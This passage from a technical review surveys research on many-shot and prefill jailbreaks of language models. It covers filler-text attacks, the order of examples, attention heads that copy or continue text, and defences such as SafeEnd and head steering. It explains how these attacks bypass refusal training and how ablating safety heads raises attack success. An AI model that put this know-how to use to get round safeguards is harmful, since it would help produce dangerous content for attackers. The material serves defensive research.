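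Two of their other experiments suggest that the model learns something more abstract than which tokens to repeat. In one, they asked for help with deception. The attack worked after examples of every other kind of harm, but failed when all the examples involved discrimination. In the other, they replaced the labels "user" and "assistant" with unrelated words such as "banana" and "orange". Over the first few exchanges, the residual stream at these words came to resemble the residual stream at the usual labels. The model was identifying the speakers from the dialogue, which takes more than copying tokens.

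### Filler text can weaken refusals too

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, found that many-shot jailbreaks often still worked when the harmful examples were replaced with something harmless. This suggests that the attacks don't work only because the model learns from harmful examples. The researchers used 50 clearly harmful requests and filled the preceding context with up to 128,000 tokens of different material, in models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families.

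Harmless questions and answers worked about as well as harmful ones, and better in the Llama models. In those models, repeating a single example throughout the prompt also beat a varied set of harmful examples. Meaningless Latin-style filler matched or beat the harmful examples. Success depended mainly on the length of the prompt, rather than on whether the researchers filled that length with 128, 512 or 2,048 examples.

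Success also didn't show the steady rise that a power law would predict. It typically peaked around 500 to 1,000 tokens, fell, and then rose again near the maximum length. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the attack exploits something besides in-context learning.

The result for meaningless prose is the hardest to explain by copying, because that text contains no compliant answers. Perhaps the heads that support refusal attend less to the request when the prompt is long. Kim and colleagues did not examine individual heads, so this is a guess.

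After an initial comparison of instructions, all the experiments combined the filler with a malicious instruction. With a harmless instruction, the models mostly resisted until the prompt neared its maximum length. The filler may therefore have made the malicious instruction more effective rather than weakening refusal by itself.

In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, harmful examples worked better than harmless ones, as the in-context learning account predicts. The pattern reversed in the version trained as an assistant. Meta had reported training Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot jailbreaks, which may have made the model resist harmful examples while leaving it vulnerable to other long prompts. A finding about copying heads in a base model may therefore not apply to the assistant built from it.

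### Mixing harmless and harmful examples

Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, tested more directly what the model learns from examples. They put a mixture of harmless and harmful examples before each of 1,404 harmful requests, drawing two random sets of examples per request. The assistant gave a helpful answer in every example.

With the total number of examples fixed, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B complied more often as the proportion of harmful examples rose. This is evidence against the idea that the examples teach a general rule that the assistant helps with everything, because harmless and harmful examples would then be interchangeable. GPT-OSS-20B seldom complied with any mixture, though the proportion had a small, statistically detectable effect in its longer prompts.

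The researchers then varied the number of harmless examples, $N_b$, with the number of harmful ones, $N_h$, held at 8, 16 or 32. They fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the logarithm of the odds that the model complies:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log(N_h + 1) + \beta_2 \log(N_b + 1)$$

Harmless examples make harmful compliance less likely if $\beta_2$ is negative and more likely if it is positive. The table also shows what each coefficient implies for 31 added harmless examples, assuming natural logarithms. Adding these examples raises $N_b + 1$ from 1 to 32, which multiplies the odds of compliance by $32^{\beta_2}$.

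| Model | $\beta_2$ | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.201 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.178 | 0.54 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.012 (not significant) | 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | 1.12 |

If Llama would otherwise comply with half of the harmful requests, 31 harmless examples would lower this to about 35%. The harmless examples were mostly ordinary requests unrelated to safety. Dai and Patel suggest that the examples reinforce the model's usual role as a helpful and harmless assistant.

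This seems to conflict with the finding that harmless examples helped to jailbreak Llama models. Kim and colleagues' prompts contained a malicious instruction and could be longer, either of which may explain the difference. The two studies also counted success differently. Dai and Patel counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as compliance, even if it contained nothing harmful.

### Preference training and the order of examples

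The developers of OLMo publish versions of the model from several stages of training, so Dai and Patel could see when its response to harmless examples changed. After supervised fine-tuning, $\beta_2$ was +0.092, so 31 harmless examples would multiply the odds of harmful compliance by about 1.4. The next stage was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. After DPO, $\beta_2$ was −0.011, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and it barely changed in the final stage, reinforcement learning.

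Preference training seems to have stopped OLMo from treating ordinary helpfulness as a reason to help with harmful requests. The model's answers alone don't show whether the training changed the heads that attend to the examples or only how later layers used those heads' output. Dai and Patel also made this comparison in only one model family.

The order of the examples mattered in every model except GPT-OSS-20B. With 32 examples of each kind, Gemma's compliance rate was about 35 percentage points higher when the harmful examples came last than when they came first. The difference was about 19 points in Llama and 13 in OLMo. Putting the harmful examples in the middle was about as ineffective as putting them first, so they apparently need to be close to the request. This is evidence against the simplified model above, in which a head attends equally to every example and their order makes no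 difference.

Dai and Patel suspect that OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B to resist many-shot attacks. The model also writes a chain of thought before answering, and in earlier experiments that chain of thought almost completely determined whether it refused. Dai and Patel did not test whether GPT-OSS-20B still learns harmless tasks well from examples. If it does, a model can resist this jailbreak without giving up in-context learning.

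### Copying a format without complying

Dai and Patel found that copying the form of an answer is separable from agreeing to help. They began every example answer with the same short phrase, either a neutral label or a sentence agreeing to help, then checked whether the model's own answer began with that phrase and whether the model complied.

Llama-3.1-8B often copied the opening phrase from the examples and still refused. When the examples began with the neutral label, 86.9% of its refusals did too. When the examples began with the agreeable sentence, 51.5% of its refusals repeated that promise to help before declining. Whatever mechanism copies the phrase was working in these refusals, but it wasn't enough to produce a harmful answer.

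These results bear on how researchers should measure a jailbreak. Patching experiments often use the first token of an agreeable answer as a sign of compliance. In Llama, a head could make that token much more likely by copying it from the examples, yet have little effect on whether the model eventually refuses. Researchers who measure only the first token might mistake a head that copies the examples' format for one that helps the jailbreak work.

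Gemma-4-31B, by contrast, began 52.1% of its compliant answers with the agreeable sentence, but only 0.1% of its refusals. Dai and Patel conclude that Gemma's refusals override what the model has picked up from the examples. OLMo behaved more like Llama, though it copied the format less often. GPT-OSS-20B generally gave a standard refusal in its own format.

The Gemma result could also arise in reverse, if copying an agreeable sentence makes the model comply and so leaves few refusals that begin that way. But Gemma's refusals almost never began with the neutral label either, and there is no obvious reason that label would cause compliance. This favours Dai and Patel's reading, although neither result shows how the override works inside the model. It might suppress the copying heads, or leave them active and outweigh them.

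The results make it less likely that many-shot jailbreaks succeed just by activating copying heads more strongly. In Llama, strong copying often occurs alongside refusal, and in Gemma, refusal seems to override copying. Copying heads could still matter in Llama, since a many-shot jailbreak may need them along with something else.

### Examples as temporary fine-tuning

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, published in May 2026, proposes that reading harmful examples changes a model's activations in much the same way as fine-tuning on them would, but that the change lasts only as long as the prompt.

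The researchers put between 1 and 16 harmful examples before a fixed harmful request and recorded the activations at the last token. They plotted these activations in two dimensions chosen to capture most of the variation among ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the activations started among those for harmful prompts and moved steadily as the number of examples grew. By 16 examples, they were among those for harmless prompts.

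The mathematical argument starts from real fine-tuning. Let $Z(x;\theta)$ be the activation for request $x$ in a model with parameters $\theta$, and let $g$ be the average gradient of the model's loss over the harmful examples. A small training step of size $\eta$ changes the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta g$. The derivation then defines $Z^*$, the activation after reading the examples, as the activation after such a step:

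$$Z^* := Z(x;\ \theta - \eta g) \approx Z(x;\theta) - \eta J g$$

where the matrix $J$ describes how the activation responds to small changes in each parameter. The approximation is an ordinary first-order expansion. It correctly describes how a small amount of real fine-tuning would move the activation. But the definition on the left already assumes that reading the examples has the same effect as training on them, which is the claim that needs proving.

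A second part of the argument rewrites the effect of context as a change to the weights of an MLP. Suppose the context changes the input to a weight matrix $W$ from $a$ to $a + \Delta a$. Then

$$W(a + \Delta a) = \Big(W + \frac{(W\Delta a)\,a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2}\Big)a$$

so the model behaves as if it had different weights and the original input. This is exactly true, but it's true of any change in the input, including one caused by meaningless filler. It doesn't show that the new weights are the ones that training on harmful examples would produce.

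If $\eta$ is fixed, the first-order formula also doesn't explain why the attack's effect keeps growing as similar examples are added, because it averages over the examples. Dai and Patel found that the order of the examples matters a great deal, which the formula can't explain either, because an average is the same in any order.

A direct test would be to fine-tune a copy of the model on the same examples and compare the change in its activations with the change the prompt causes. Even a close match wouldn't rule out copying heads, since some heads must still carry information from the examples to the request.

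### Adding one refusal at the end

The same researchers propose a defence called SafeEnd, which follows the user's request with one fixed example in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. SafeEnd doesn't change the model's parameters, so developers can also use it with models they can only reach through a company's interface.

On a standard set of harmful requests, SafeEnd reduced the success of many-shot jailbreaks from 63.5% to 4.2% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 39.5% to 3.5% in Qwen2.5-7B. In GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, success fell from about 10% to between 4% and 5%. The number of harmful examples used for the Llama and Qwen baselines is unclear. The main results list both as 32-example attacks, but in a later test 63.5% is Llama's rate with 64 examples and 39.5% is Qwen's with 256. In that test, SafeEnd kept success at about 4% or less at every length from 32 to 256 examples.

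It did this with little loss of ordinary usefulness. Llama's average score on seven tests of general and long-context ability fell from 33.9 to 33.6. Its rate of refusing harmless requests rose from 9.0% to 9.2% on one test of over-refusal and from 8.0% to 8.4% on another, so the model doesn't repeat the refusal whatever the user asks.

The example's position mattered a lot. When the researchers put the same example at the start of the prompt, the attack on Llama still succeeded 58.0% of the time, and when they put it in the middle, 42.5% of the time. In 2024, Anil and colleagues had similarly found that adding examples of refusals at the start of a 205-example attack lowered its success rate only from 61% to 54%, while putting warnings both before and after the prompt lowered it to 2%.

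The researchers say SafeEnd works by pulling the model's representation of the request back to where it triggers a refusal. That can't be literally true of models such as Llama and Qwen, in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. Text added after the request can't change the activations at the request, only those at later positions, including the ones where the model writes its answer.

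A simpler explanation is that the model gives most weight to the nearest example, which is now a refusal. If so, SafeEnd may itself depend on in-context learning. Copying heads or function vector heads could be causing the model to repeat the refusal, and a developer who removed them to stop many-shot jailbreaks might make SafeEnd less effective. Testing SafeEnd before and after ablating these heads would show whether the two defences conflict.

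### Heads that copy false answers

The closest causal evidence on imitation comes from a study of wrong answers rather than harmful ones. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave language models up to 40 examples of a classification task in which every label was wrong in a consistent way, such as "sport" for every vegetable. The models increasingly gave the same wrong labels, even though they could often classify the inputs correctly.

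Most of the head experiments used GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from 2021 with no safety training. Its average accuracy over 14 datasets was 65.5% with correct examples and 37.4% with wrong ones. When Halawi and colleagues read off the model's most likely answer at each layer, the two cases looked similar until about layer 13. After that, accuracy improved with correct examples and declined with wrong ones.

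Attention heads in the later layers caused most of the decline. Zeroing all the heads after layer 16 raised accuracy with wrong examples to 47.6% and lowered accuracy with correct examples only slightly, to 64.5%. Zeroing the later MLPs instead barely helped, giving 38.0% accuracy with wrong examples.

The researchers then looked for individual heads that copy false labels, which they called false induction heads. They scored each head by how much it attended to the labels of earlier examples in the same class as the new input:

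$$\text{PM}(h) = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{same class}} A^{(h)}(x, y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{other classes}} A^{(h)}(x, y_i)$$

Here $A^{(h)}(x, y_i)$ is the attention from the new input to the label of example $i$, and $m$ is the number of possible labels. If the new input is "beet", a high-scoring head attends to the labels after "tomato" and "garlic". This is an induction pattern, but the head matches by category rather than by exact token.

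Halawi and colleagues zeroed the outputs of the five highest-scoring heads, about 1% of the total. This reduced the gap between accuracy with correct examples in the prompt and accuracy with wrong ones by an average of 38.9%. Accuracy with correct examples fell by only 1.26 points on average, and zeroing five random heads barely improved accuracy with wrong ones. The researchers had chosen the heads using a separate toy dataset, so the effect carried over to tasks not used in the selection.

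They also measured how the heads' outputs affect the label scores. On the toy dataset, the five heads raised the wrong label's score by an average of 6.5 more than the correct label's. For 100 random sets of five heads, the average difference was −0.04.

Removing a few heads made the model less likely to imitate bad examples and barely affected its use of good ones, which is close to what a defender wants. But most of the gap remained, and the benefit was less consistent when only some of the labels were wrong. With half of them wrong, the gap shrank by an average of 15.1%, but it widened on several datasets. The researchers used only zero ablation and suggest mean ablation for future work.

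Removing heads that copy labels lowered GPT-J's performance only slightly when the examples were correct. This may be because GPT-J could often classify the inputs without relying on the examples' labels. Performance could drop far more on a task that the model can learn only from the prompt.

The experiment also did not involve refusal, which a many-shot jailbreak has to overcome. Late heads that copy a label might have little to do with overcoming refusal. They may also differ from the heads that researchers find with repeated random tokens. Those heads are mostly in the early-middle layers.

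### Similar heads support useful learning

Ignoring the examples improves accuracy when they are wrong, but sometimes the user wants the model to follow examples that contradict what it learned in training. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) studied such a case in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*. They showed models sums in which every answer was one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, then asked for 3 + 3, where following the pattern gives 7. In their main evaluation, the test answer never appeared among the examples, so the model couldn't copy it.

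In Gemma-2-9B, path patching identified a circuit much like the induction circuit:

1. In each example, the model works out the ordinary sum before it reads the answer. At the answer, previous-token heads record that it differs from what the model expected.
2. At the final equals sign, heads in later layers attend to the earlier answers and retrieve this difference. Ye and colleagues call them function induction heads, because they carry forward an operation, here "add one", instead of a token.
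3. Heads in the last two layers seem to combine this with the ordinary sum to give the final answer.

With 16 examples, the intact model followed the pattern on 86% of the questions. Ye and colleagues then replaced the outputs of six function induction heads with their outputs on a prompt containing ordinary sums. Accuracy on the shifted sums fell to zero, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads had little effect.

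Each head contributed a different part of the operation. For example, one raised the score of the next number up, while another lowered the score of the original number. A defender who ablated only the strongest head might therefore leave much of the operation intact.

The same six heads also contributed to four other kinds of task: adding two to every sum, shifting the letters of multiple-choice answers, shifting letters in a simple cipher, and adding in base 8. Ablating the heads substantially reduced accuracy on each altered task and made the model more likely to give the ordinary answer. On the multiple-choice and cipher tasks, the model sometimes still followed the pattern, so other components must also have contributed.

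These heads are distinct from function vector heads. In Llama-2-7B, Ye and colleagues found them in layers 29 to 31, while earlier work had found that model's function vector heads before layer 20. A many-shot experiment that tested only standard induction heads and function vector heads could therefore miss a third mechanism.

That mechanism could plausibly explain many-shot jailbreaks. A safety-trained model would normally refuse each harmful question in the examples, but the invented assistant answers it. Late heads might retrieve the difference between the expected refusal and the answer, then apply it to the real request. Ye and colleagues did not test this, but they suggest that similar mechanisms might explain why models sometimes agree too readily with users or change their stated beliefs during a conversation.

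If jailbreaks do use such heads, removing them could make the model worse at legitimate tasks. Wrong labels, altered arithmetic and harmful compliance all require examples to override the model's usual answer, but so do many legitimate requests, such as following a company's unusual way of classifying complaints. A defender would need to find heads that respond to the harmful content of the examples, not just to how unexpected they are.

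### The missing experiment

A literature search found no study that selected heads by a copying score and ablated them under a many-shot jailbreak, though one may exist. The closest work in some respects is by Deng and colleagues, who ablated heads under a different jailbreak. Their attack writes the start of the model's answer, and they chose heads by how much each one affected that attack, not by how well it copies.

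*ASGuard* also selected heads by their role in particular attacks. It tested whether ablating or rescaling "temporal heads", which other work had linked to how models handle time, would affect the jailbreak that moves a request into the past tense. The effect was negligible, even though these heads seem an obvious choice. The missing experiment could likewise show that copying heads matter little to many-shot jailbreaks, despite the apparent connection.

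Researchers could estimate the power law's $C$ and $\alpha$ before and after the ablation, using prompts with, say, 4, 16, 64 and 256 examples, rather than measure success at only one prompt length. If the copying heads help the model learn from the examples, ablating them should reduce $\alpha$. If the ablation only makes the model more cautious, it may raise $C$ and leave $\alpha$ unchanged, as safety training did.

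Suppose again that $C$ is 10 and $K$ is zero. If the ablation halves $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.25, the loss with 256 examples rises from 0.625 to 2.5, and the probability of a harmful answer falls from about 54% to 8%. The researchers would also need to fit the curve for harmless tasks with equally long prompts. If $\alpha$ fell just as much on those tasks, the result would support the idea that jailbreaks and ordinary in-context learning share a mechanism, but also mean that removing the heads makes the model worse at learning from its users' examples.

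## Jailbreaks that begin the answer for the model

A prefill jailbreak can be only a few words long and needs no worked examples, so it may give the model no task to infer and very little text to copy. Yet in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) used prefill attacks to obtain harmful answers from all 50 models they tested, each of which had downloadable weights. Companies that host a model can block the attack by not letting users supply the start of an answer. Claude 4.6 and later models don't accept a prefill, according to Agno's software changelog, *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). But anyone who runs a downloaded model can write whatever they like into its answer.

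### Why a begun answer tends to continue

Let $x$ be the request and $\hat y_1, \dots, \hat y_k$ the tokens of the supplied opening. The model computes the next token's probability as

$$P(y_{k+1} \mid x, \hat y_1, \dots, \hat y_k)$$

which is the same calculation it would make if it had produced the opening itself. The only sign of who wrote what is the marker that separates the user's message from the assistant's turn. In training, the text after that marker is always an answer. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) argues that the model therefore treats a supplied opening as its own output, and not as an instruction to judge.

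Once an answer is under way, the next token also becomes easier to predict. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, call this autoregressive consistency. In its idealised form, a base model becomes almost certain of each token after some position $t_c$:

$$P_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_t) > 1 - \epsilon \quad \text{for all } t > t_c$$

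The test used 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. In the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token in both kinds of answer rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off. The base models were therefore good at continuing refusals as well as harmful answers, even without any training to refuse.

Refusal training may change the start of an answer most because the base model can already continue a refusal once it has begun. When a model trains on an example answer, the push on the correct token's logit is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. If the base model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 0.05, $1 - p$ is 0.95. If it gives a later token a probability of 0.98, $1 - p$ is only 0.02. Training thus teaches the model to begin a refusal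 and relies on its existing ability to continue one. An attacker who supplies a different beginning bypasses the part of the answer that training changed most.

The measured probabilities are much less extreme than in this example. They levelled off around 0.5, which Lyu and colleagues consider high for open-ended text, where many wordings are possible. At 0.5 the push is still half its maximum, so later tokens should also receive a fair amount of training. The argument therefore explains why refusal training affects the first tokens more, but not why it would leave the later ones untouched.

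Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case where the model wrote the opening itself. A jailbreak hid the dangerous word in a puzzle, and Claude 3.5 Haiku solved the puzzle and began to answer. The researchers found that features promoting correct grammar and self-consistency then influenced what it wrote. Haiku completed its sentence and refused at the start of the next one. According to the researchers, these features put pressure on the model to continue even when it has detected that it should refuse.

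All this suggests that prefill jailbreaks exploit a general ability to continue an answer. Weakening that ability might also make refusals less stable, since the model has to continue those too. None of these accounts identifies the attention heads responsible for it.

### Safety heads and continuation heads

Deng and colleagues looked for those heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their jailbreak takes a phrase that begins a set of instructions and places it after the user's message, where the model's answer should start. Llama never gave a harmful answer when the phrase was inside the user's message. Moving the phrase to the start of the answer raised attack success to 16% on AdvBench (520 harmful requests), 26% on JailbreakBench (100 requests) and 58% on MaliciousInstruct (100 requests). Qwen sometimes complied even when the phrase was inside the message, but moving it raised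 success by more than 30 percentage points on several of the sets.

The researchers ranked the heads by path patching between the two versions of a prompt. They then zeroed each of the top ten during the jailbreak and labelled it a safety head if the attack success rate rose or a continuation head if it fell. In Llama, for example, head 7 in layer 27 is a safety head and head 17 in layer 13 is a continuation head. The ranking is hard to interpret because their patching formula doesn't match their procedure. The labels are more reliable, because they depend only on how zeroing each head changed the attack success rate.

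The table gives Llama's attack success rate with up to three heads of each kind removed. The figures for random heads are averages over three groups.

| Requests | Heads removed | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Continuation | 16.0% | 14.8% | 13.5% | 11.2% |
| | Safety | 16.0% | 20.8% | 27.1% | 34.0% |
| | Random | 16.0% | 15.6% | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| JailbreakBench | Continuation | 26.0% | 22.0% | 21.0% | 20.0% |
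| | Safety | 26.0% | 28.0% | 33.0% | 38.0% |
| | Random | 26.0% | 26.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct | Continuation | 58.0% | 46.0% | 45.0% | 44.0% |
| | Safety | 58.0% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 75.0% |
| | Random | 58.0% | 56.0% | 56.0% | 58.0% |

The continuation heads contribute to the jailbreak, but most of its effect remains without them. Removing three of them gives necessity scores of 0.30, 0.23 and 0.24 on the three sets. On JailbreakBench, the whole effect amounts to six requests. Deng and colleagues labeled the heads by their effects on these same sets, which tends to exaggerate the effects. That probably doesn't explain the whole effect, since removing random heads never changed attack success by more than two points.

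On AdvBench, removing safety heads raised attack success by 18 points, while removing the same number of continuation heads lowered it by less than five. One explanation is that Llama's refusals depend on a few heads, while its ability to continue text is spread over many. If so, a defender would have to remove many more continuation heads to stop the attack, and would probably damage the model's ordinary writing well before that.

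Deng and colleagues also multiplied the heads' outputs instead of removing them:

$$h' = w\,h$$

Here $h$ is a head's output, and $w$ is 0 for ablation and 1 for the normal model. Amplifying the heads had much larger effects than removing them. Amplifying safety heads sharply reduced attack success, with little further reduction above $w = 4$, and amplifying continuation heads increased it. These results confirm that the two types of heads can push the model in opposite directions. They are weaker evidence of how much the heads normally contribute, because later layers would rarely, if ever, receive an output several times its usual size.

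The safety heads seem to have different functions in the two models. Deng and colleagues asked each model to say in one word whether a request was harmful. Removing Llama's safety heads reduced the share of harmful requests it recognised from 89.0% to 51.5%. Qwen's score stayed at 97.1% without its safety heads, so it evidently didn't need them to recognise harm. Amplifying them fivefold reduced Qwen's score to 44.6%, which Deng and colleagues attribute to an exaggerated tendency to refuse. The drop could also reflect general damage from such a strong intervention.

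### Head Competition Steering

Deng and colleagues turned this opposition into a defence, Head Competition Steering. It amplifies both groups of heads, with $w = 3$, and contrasts their effects on the next token. This is a form of contrastive decoding, a technique that favours tokens which one version of a model prefers more strongly than another does. A common formula for it, written here for the two groups of heads, is

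$$s(y) = z_{\text{safety}}(y) + \alpha\,\big[z_{\text{safety}}(y) - z_{\text{continuation}}(y)\big]$$

where $z_{\text{safety}}(y)$ is the logit of token $y$ with the safety heads amplified, $z_{\text{continuation}}(y)$ is its logit with the continuation heads amplified, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the contrast.

Suppose a word that begins a refusal has a logit of 2 when the safety heads are amplified and 1 when the continuation heads are amplified, while a word that continues the harmful answer has logits of 3 and 4. The harmful word has the higher logit in both cases. With $\alpha = 2$, however, the refusal word scores $2 + 2(2-1) = 4$ and the harmful word scores $3 + 2(3-4) = 1$, so the model begins to refuse.

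The researchers then trained a copy of the original model on the steered model's answers to AdvBench requests, a process called distillation. The copy needs no steering when it runs. The next table compares both methods with steering random heads and with ordinary safety fine-tuning. MMLU tests knowledge, and IFEval tests how well a model follows instructions.

| Model and defence | JailbreakBench attack success | MaliciousInstruct attack success | MMLU | IFEval |
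|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 26.0% | 58.0% | 47.1 | 31.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 8.0% | 10.0% | 44.2 | 26.3 |
| Steering random heads | 24.0% | 53.0% | 47.1 | 28.8 |
| Steering | 11.0% | 10.0% | 48.1 | 29.8 |
| Distillation | 9.0% | 12.0% | 47.7 | 31.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.0% | 68.0% | 74.1 | 72.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 18.0% | 11.0% | 70.6 | 59.2 |
| Steering random heads | 30.0% | 67.0% | 74.0 | 65.1 |
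| Steering | 9.0% | 7.0% | 71.8 | 61.6 |
| Distillation | 8.0% | 5.0% | 74.1 | 71.9 |

Steering reduced attack success far more than removing the continuation heads did. Steering random heads gave little of the benefit, so the choice of heads matters. But because the method opposes the continuation heads and strengthens the safety heads at the same time, these results don't show how much each contributes to the gain.

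The main side effect was a drop in Qwen's instruction-following score from 72.5 to 61.6. Steering random heads lowered it to 65.1, so about two-thirds of the drop seems to come from the steering method rather than these particular heads. Distillation reversed nearly all of the drop. Deng and colleagues suggest that intervening at every token makes the output unstable, while a trained copy can learn the safer behaviour without that instability.

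The distilled model still has all its continuation heads and runs them normally. Its success is therefore evidence that head-level steering can produce good training examples, but not that a developer can safely remove the heads.

The results may also be somewhat optimistic. Deng and colleagues seem to have chosen $\alpha$ by comparing attack success on the same two sets of requests as in the table. The choice mattered, since raising $\alpha$ from 2 to 4 increased Qwen's attack success from 9% to 18% on one set and from 7% to 18% on the other. Neither MMLU nor IFEval was designed to measure over-refusal, so a model could keep its scores while refusing more harmless requests that sound dangerous.

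### Whether continuation heads copy

Deng and colleagues didn't score any of these heads for induction or retrieval, so the link between continuation heads and copying heads is untested. Removing a head could lower attack success because the head copies words from the request, keeps a list in order, carries the topic forward or supports fluent writing in general. One of Llama's continuation heads is in layer 13, a plausible place for any of these functions.

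The test would take few resources, and researchers have already run it for another behaviour. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comes to agree with a user's stated opinion. The study found ten "opinion heads" that help cause this agreement. They looked like possible copying heads because the user's opinion often contains the answer the model then gives.

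The researchers scored all 1,024 heads on repeated random tokens, checking both where each head attended and whether it promoted the token it attended to. Seven heads met both criteria for induction. None of the ten opinion heads did, and their copying scores were all close to zero. These ten heads also carried opinions that described an answer without using any of its words, which token-by-token copying can't explain.

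This shows that heads can reuse something from the context, and behave much like copying heads, without being induction heads. It doesn't settle what continuation heads do, since agreeing with a user isn't the same as continuing a harmful answer.

### Recognising harm while complying

Kwon studied the prefill jailbreak without starting from particular heads. Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, which refused all 100 harmful requests when asked plainly but only three when its answer was begun for it with a short agreeable opening. Larger models resisted somewhat better. Refusals fell from 98% to 24% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 15% in Phi-3-medium (14 billion parameters).

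The small model still represented the requests as harmful. Kwon trained a classifier to score harmfulness from 0 to 1, using the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. The requests that the model complied with averaged 0.975, compared with 0.966 for the harmful requests it refused when asked plainly and 0.055 for harmless ones.

The jailbreak couldn't have changed these scores, because text added after the prompt can't alter what the model has already computed for the prompt. As Kwon acknowledges, the informative finding is that the scores were high. The model complied even though it had detected the harm.

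When the opening was less committal, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and complied with 29. It was still more likely to refuse requests with higher harm scores, but the scores predicted its choice only moderately well (0.63 to 0.72, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

*J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) tracked signals of harm and refusal after the prompt, through each token of the supplied opening and into the model's own text. It measured how strongly the residual stream pointed towards words such as "illegal" or "sorry", compared with the normal level on harmless requests. Both signals weakened as the opening went on. By its end, the refusal signal had fallen to the normal level, while the harm signal was still above it. Kwon's finding that the representation of harm is intact therefore applies to the prompt but not to the start of the answer.

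Yang and colleagues then added the lost refusal signal back during the opening and the rest of the answer, which substantially reduced attack success in several model families. Kwon got a similar result by measuring how the residual stream differed between ordinary refusals and jailbroken answers, then adding that difference during the first half of the answer. Refusals rose from about zero to 74%, while adding a random vector of the same length restored none. On harmless requests, refusals rose only from 12% to 18%. Models can therefore still refuse after a supplied opening if the right internal state is restored early enough.

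### Cutting attention to the opening

Kwon next tested whether the model needs to keep attending to the opening in order to comply. At each of the first nine steps after the opening, he reduced the attention that every head in every layer paid to the opening's tokens, then rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one. If $A_{ij}$ is the original attention from position $i$ to an opening token $j$, and $a_i$ is the total attention from $i$ to the whole opening, the new weight is

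$$A'_{ij} = \frac{(1-\lambda)\,A_{ij}}{1 - \lambda a_i}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the heads can't attend to the opening at all. The opening had received only about 8% of their attention on average, and the control removed the same amount from other tokens in the prompt.

| Change to attention in Qwen2.5-1.5B | Refusals | Answers with harmful instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 51% |
| Opening cut, early steps | 24% | 18% |
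| Opening cut, all steps | 29% | 3% |
| Opening cut, late steps only | 4% | 53% |
| Opening halved, early steps | 3% | 49% |
| Other tokens cut, early steps | 1% | 50% |

The early cut raised the refusal rate by 21 percentage points (95% confidence interval 12 to 30). The output stayed coherent, and refusals of harmless requests rose only from 0% to 4%. The result was similar in Phi-3-mini, a model from another family, where the refusal rate rose from 1% to 25%.

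Most answers still didn't become refusals. One reason may be that the cut comes slightly too late. The model computes its first new token at the last position of the opening, before the cut takes effect, and each new token can carry forward information from the opening. Harmful content also fell by more than refusals rose, so some answers lost their harmful instructions without becoming refusals.

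These results fit two explanations. The opening might suppress a safety mechanism, which recovers when the model can no longer attend to the opening. Or the model might use the opening to decide what to write next, as it would with any text, and refuse by default when it can no longer use the opening.

To separate them, Kwon made the same cut in the base version of the model, which had no safety training. If the cut worked only by freeing a safety mechanism, it should have done little there. Instead, harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, while the equal-attention control left it at 64%. In the 7-billion-parameter base model, the cut lowered it from 68% to 30%, while the control lowered it only to 66%. In both models, cutting attention only at later steps had almost no effect.

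The cut therefore mainly disrupts a general process of continuing text. Safety training seems to determine what the model does when that process fails. The trained model often refuses, whereas the base model's answer deteriorates. This also explains a seemingly odd result in the 7-billion-parameter assistant, where the early cut eliminated harmful instructions but didn't raise the refusal rate.

Another of Kwon's tests supports the same conclusion. He kept the user's request harmful but began the model's answer with an equally agreeable opening that introduced a harmless piece of writing. The small model gave no harmful instructions and rarely refused. It was continuing whatever the opening had begun, so an agreeable phrase alone wasn't enough to produce a harmful answer.

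Safety training does seem to add a shift toward refusal. When the cut made the next word of the harmful answer less likely, 24% of the lost probability in the assistant went to words that begin a refusal, compared with 3% in the base model. Kwon can't tell whether this comes from a suppressed safety mechanism recovering or from a learned habit of refusing when nothing else is likely. The shift is small compared with the general loss of the continuation.

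### Why the cut doesn't single out induction heads

The cut blocked attention to the opening in every head of every layer. This affected induction heads, but also heads that track grammar, topic or format, and any function vector heads that read the task from the opening. The base-model control can't separate the effects of these kinds of heads either, because base models have all of them.

It is also unusual for an induction head to attend to a short opening. When the model begins a new answer, many of the words it can usefully repeat are in the user's request, such as the name of the thing it was asked about. The cut did not affect attention to the request, so copying heads could have kept supplying words from it throughout the experiment.

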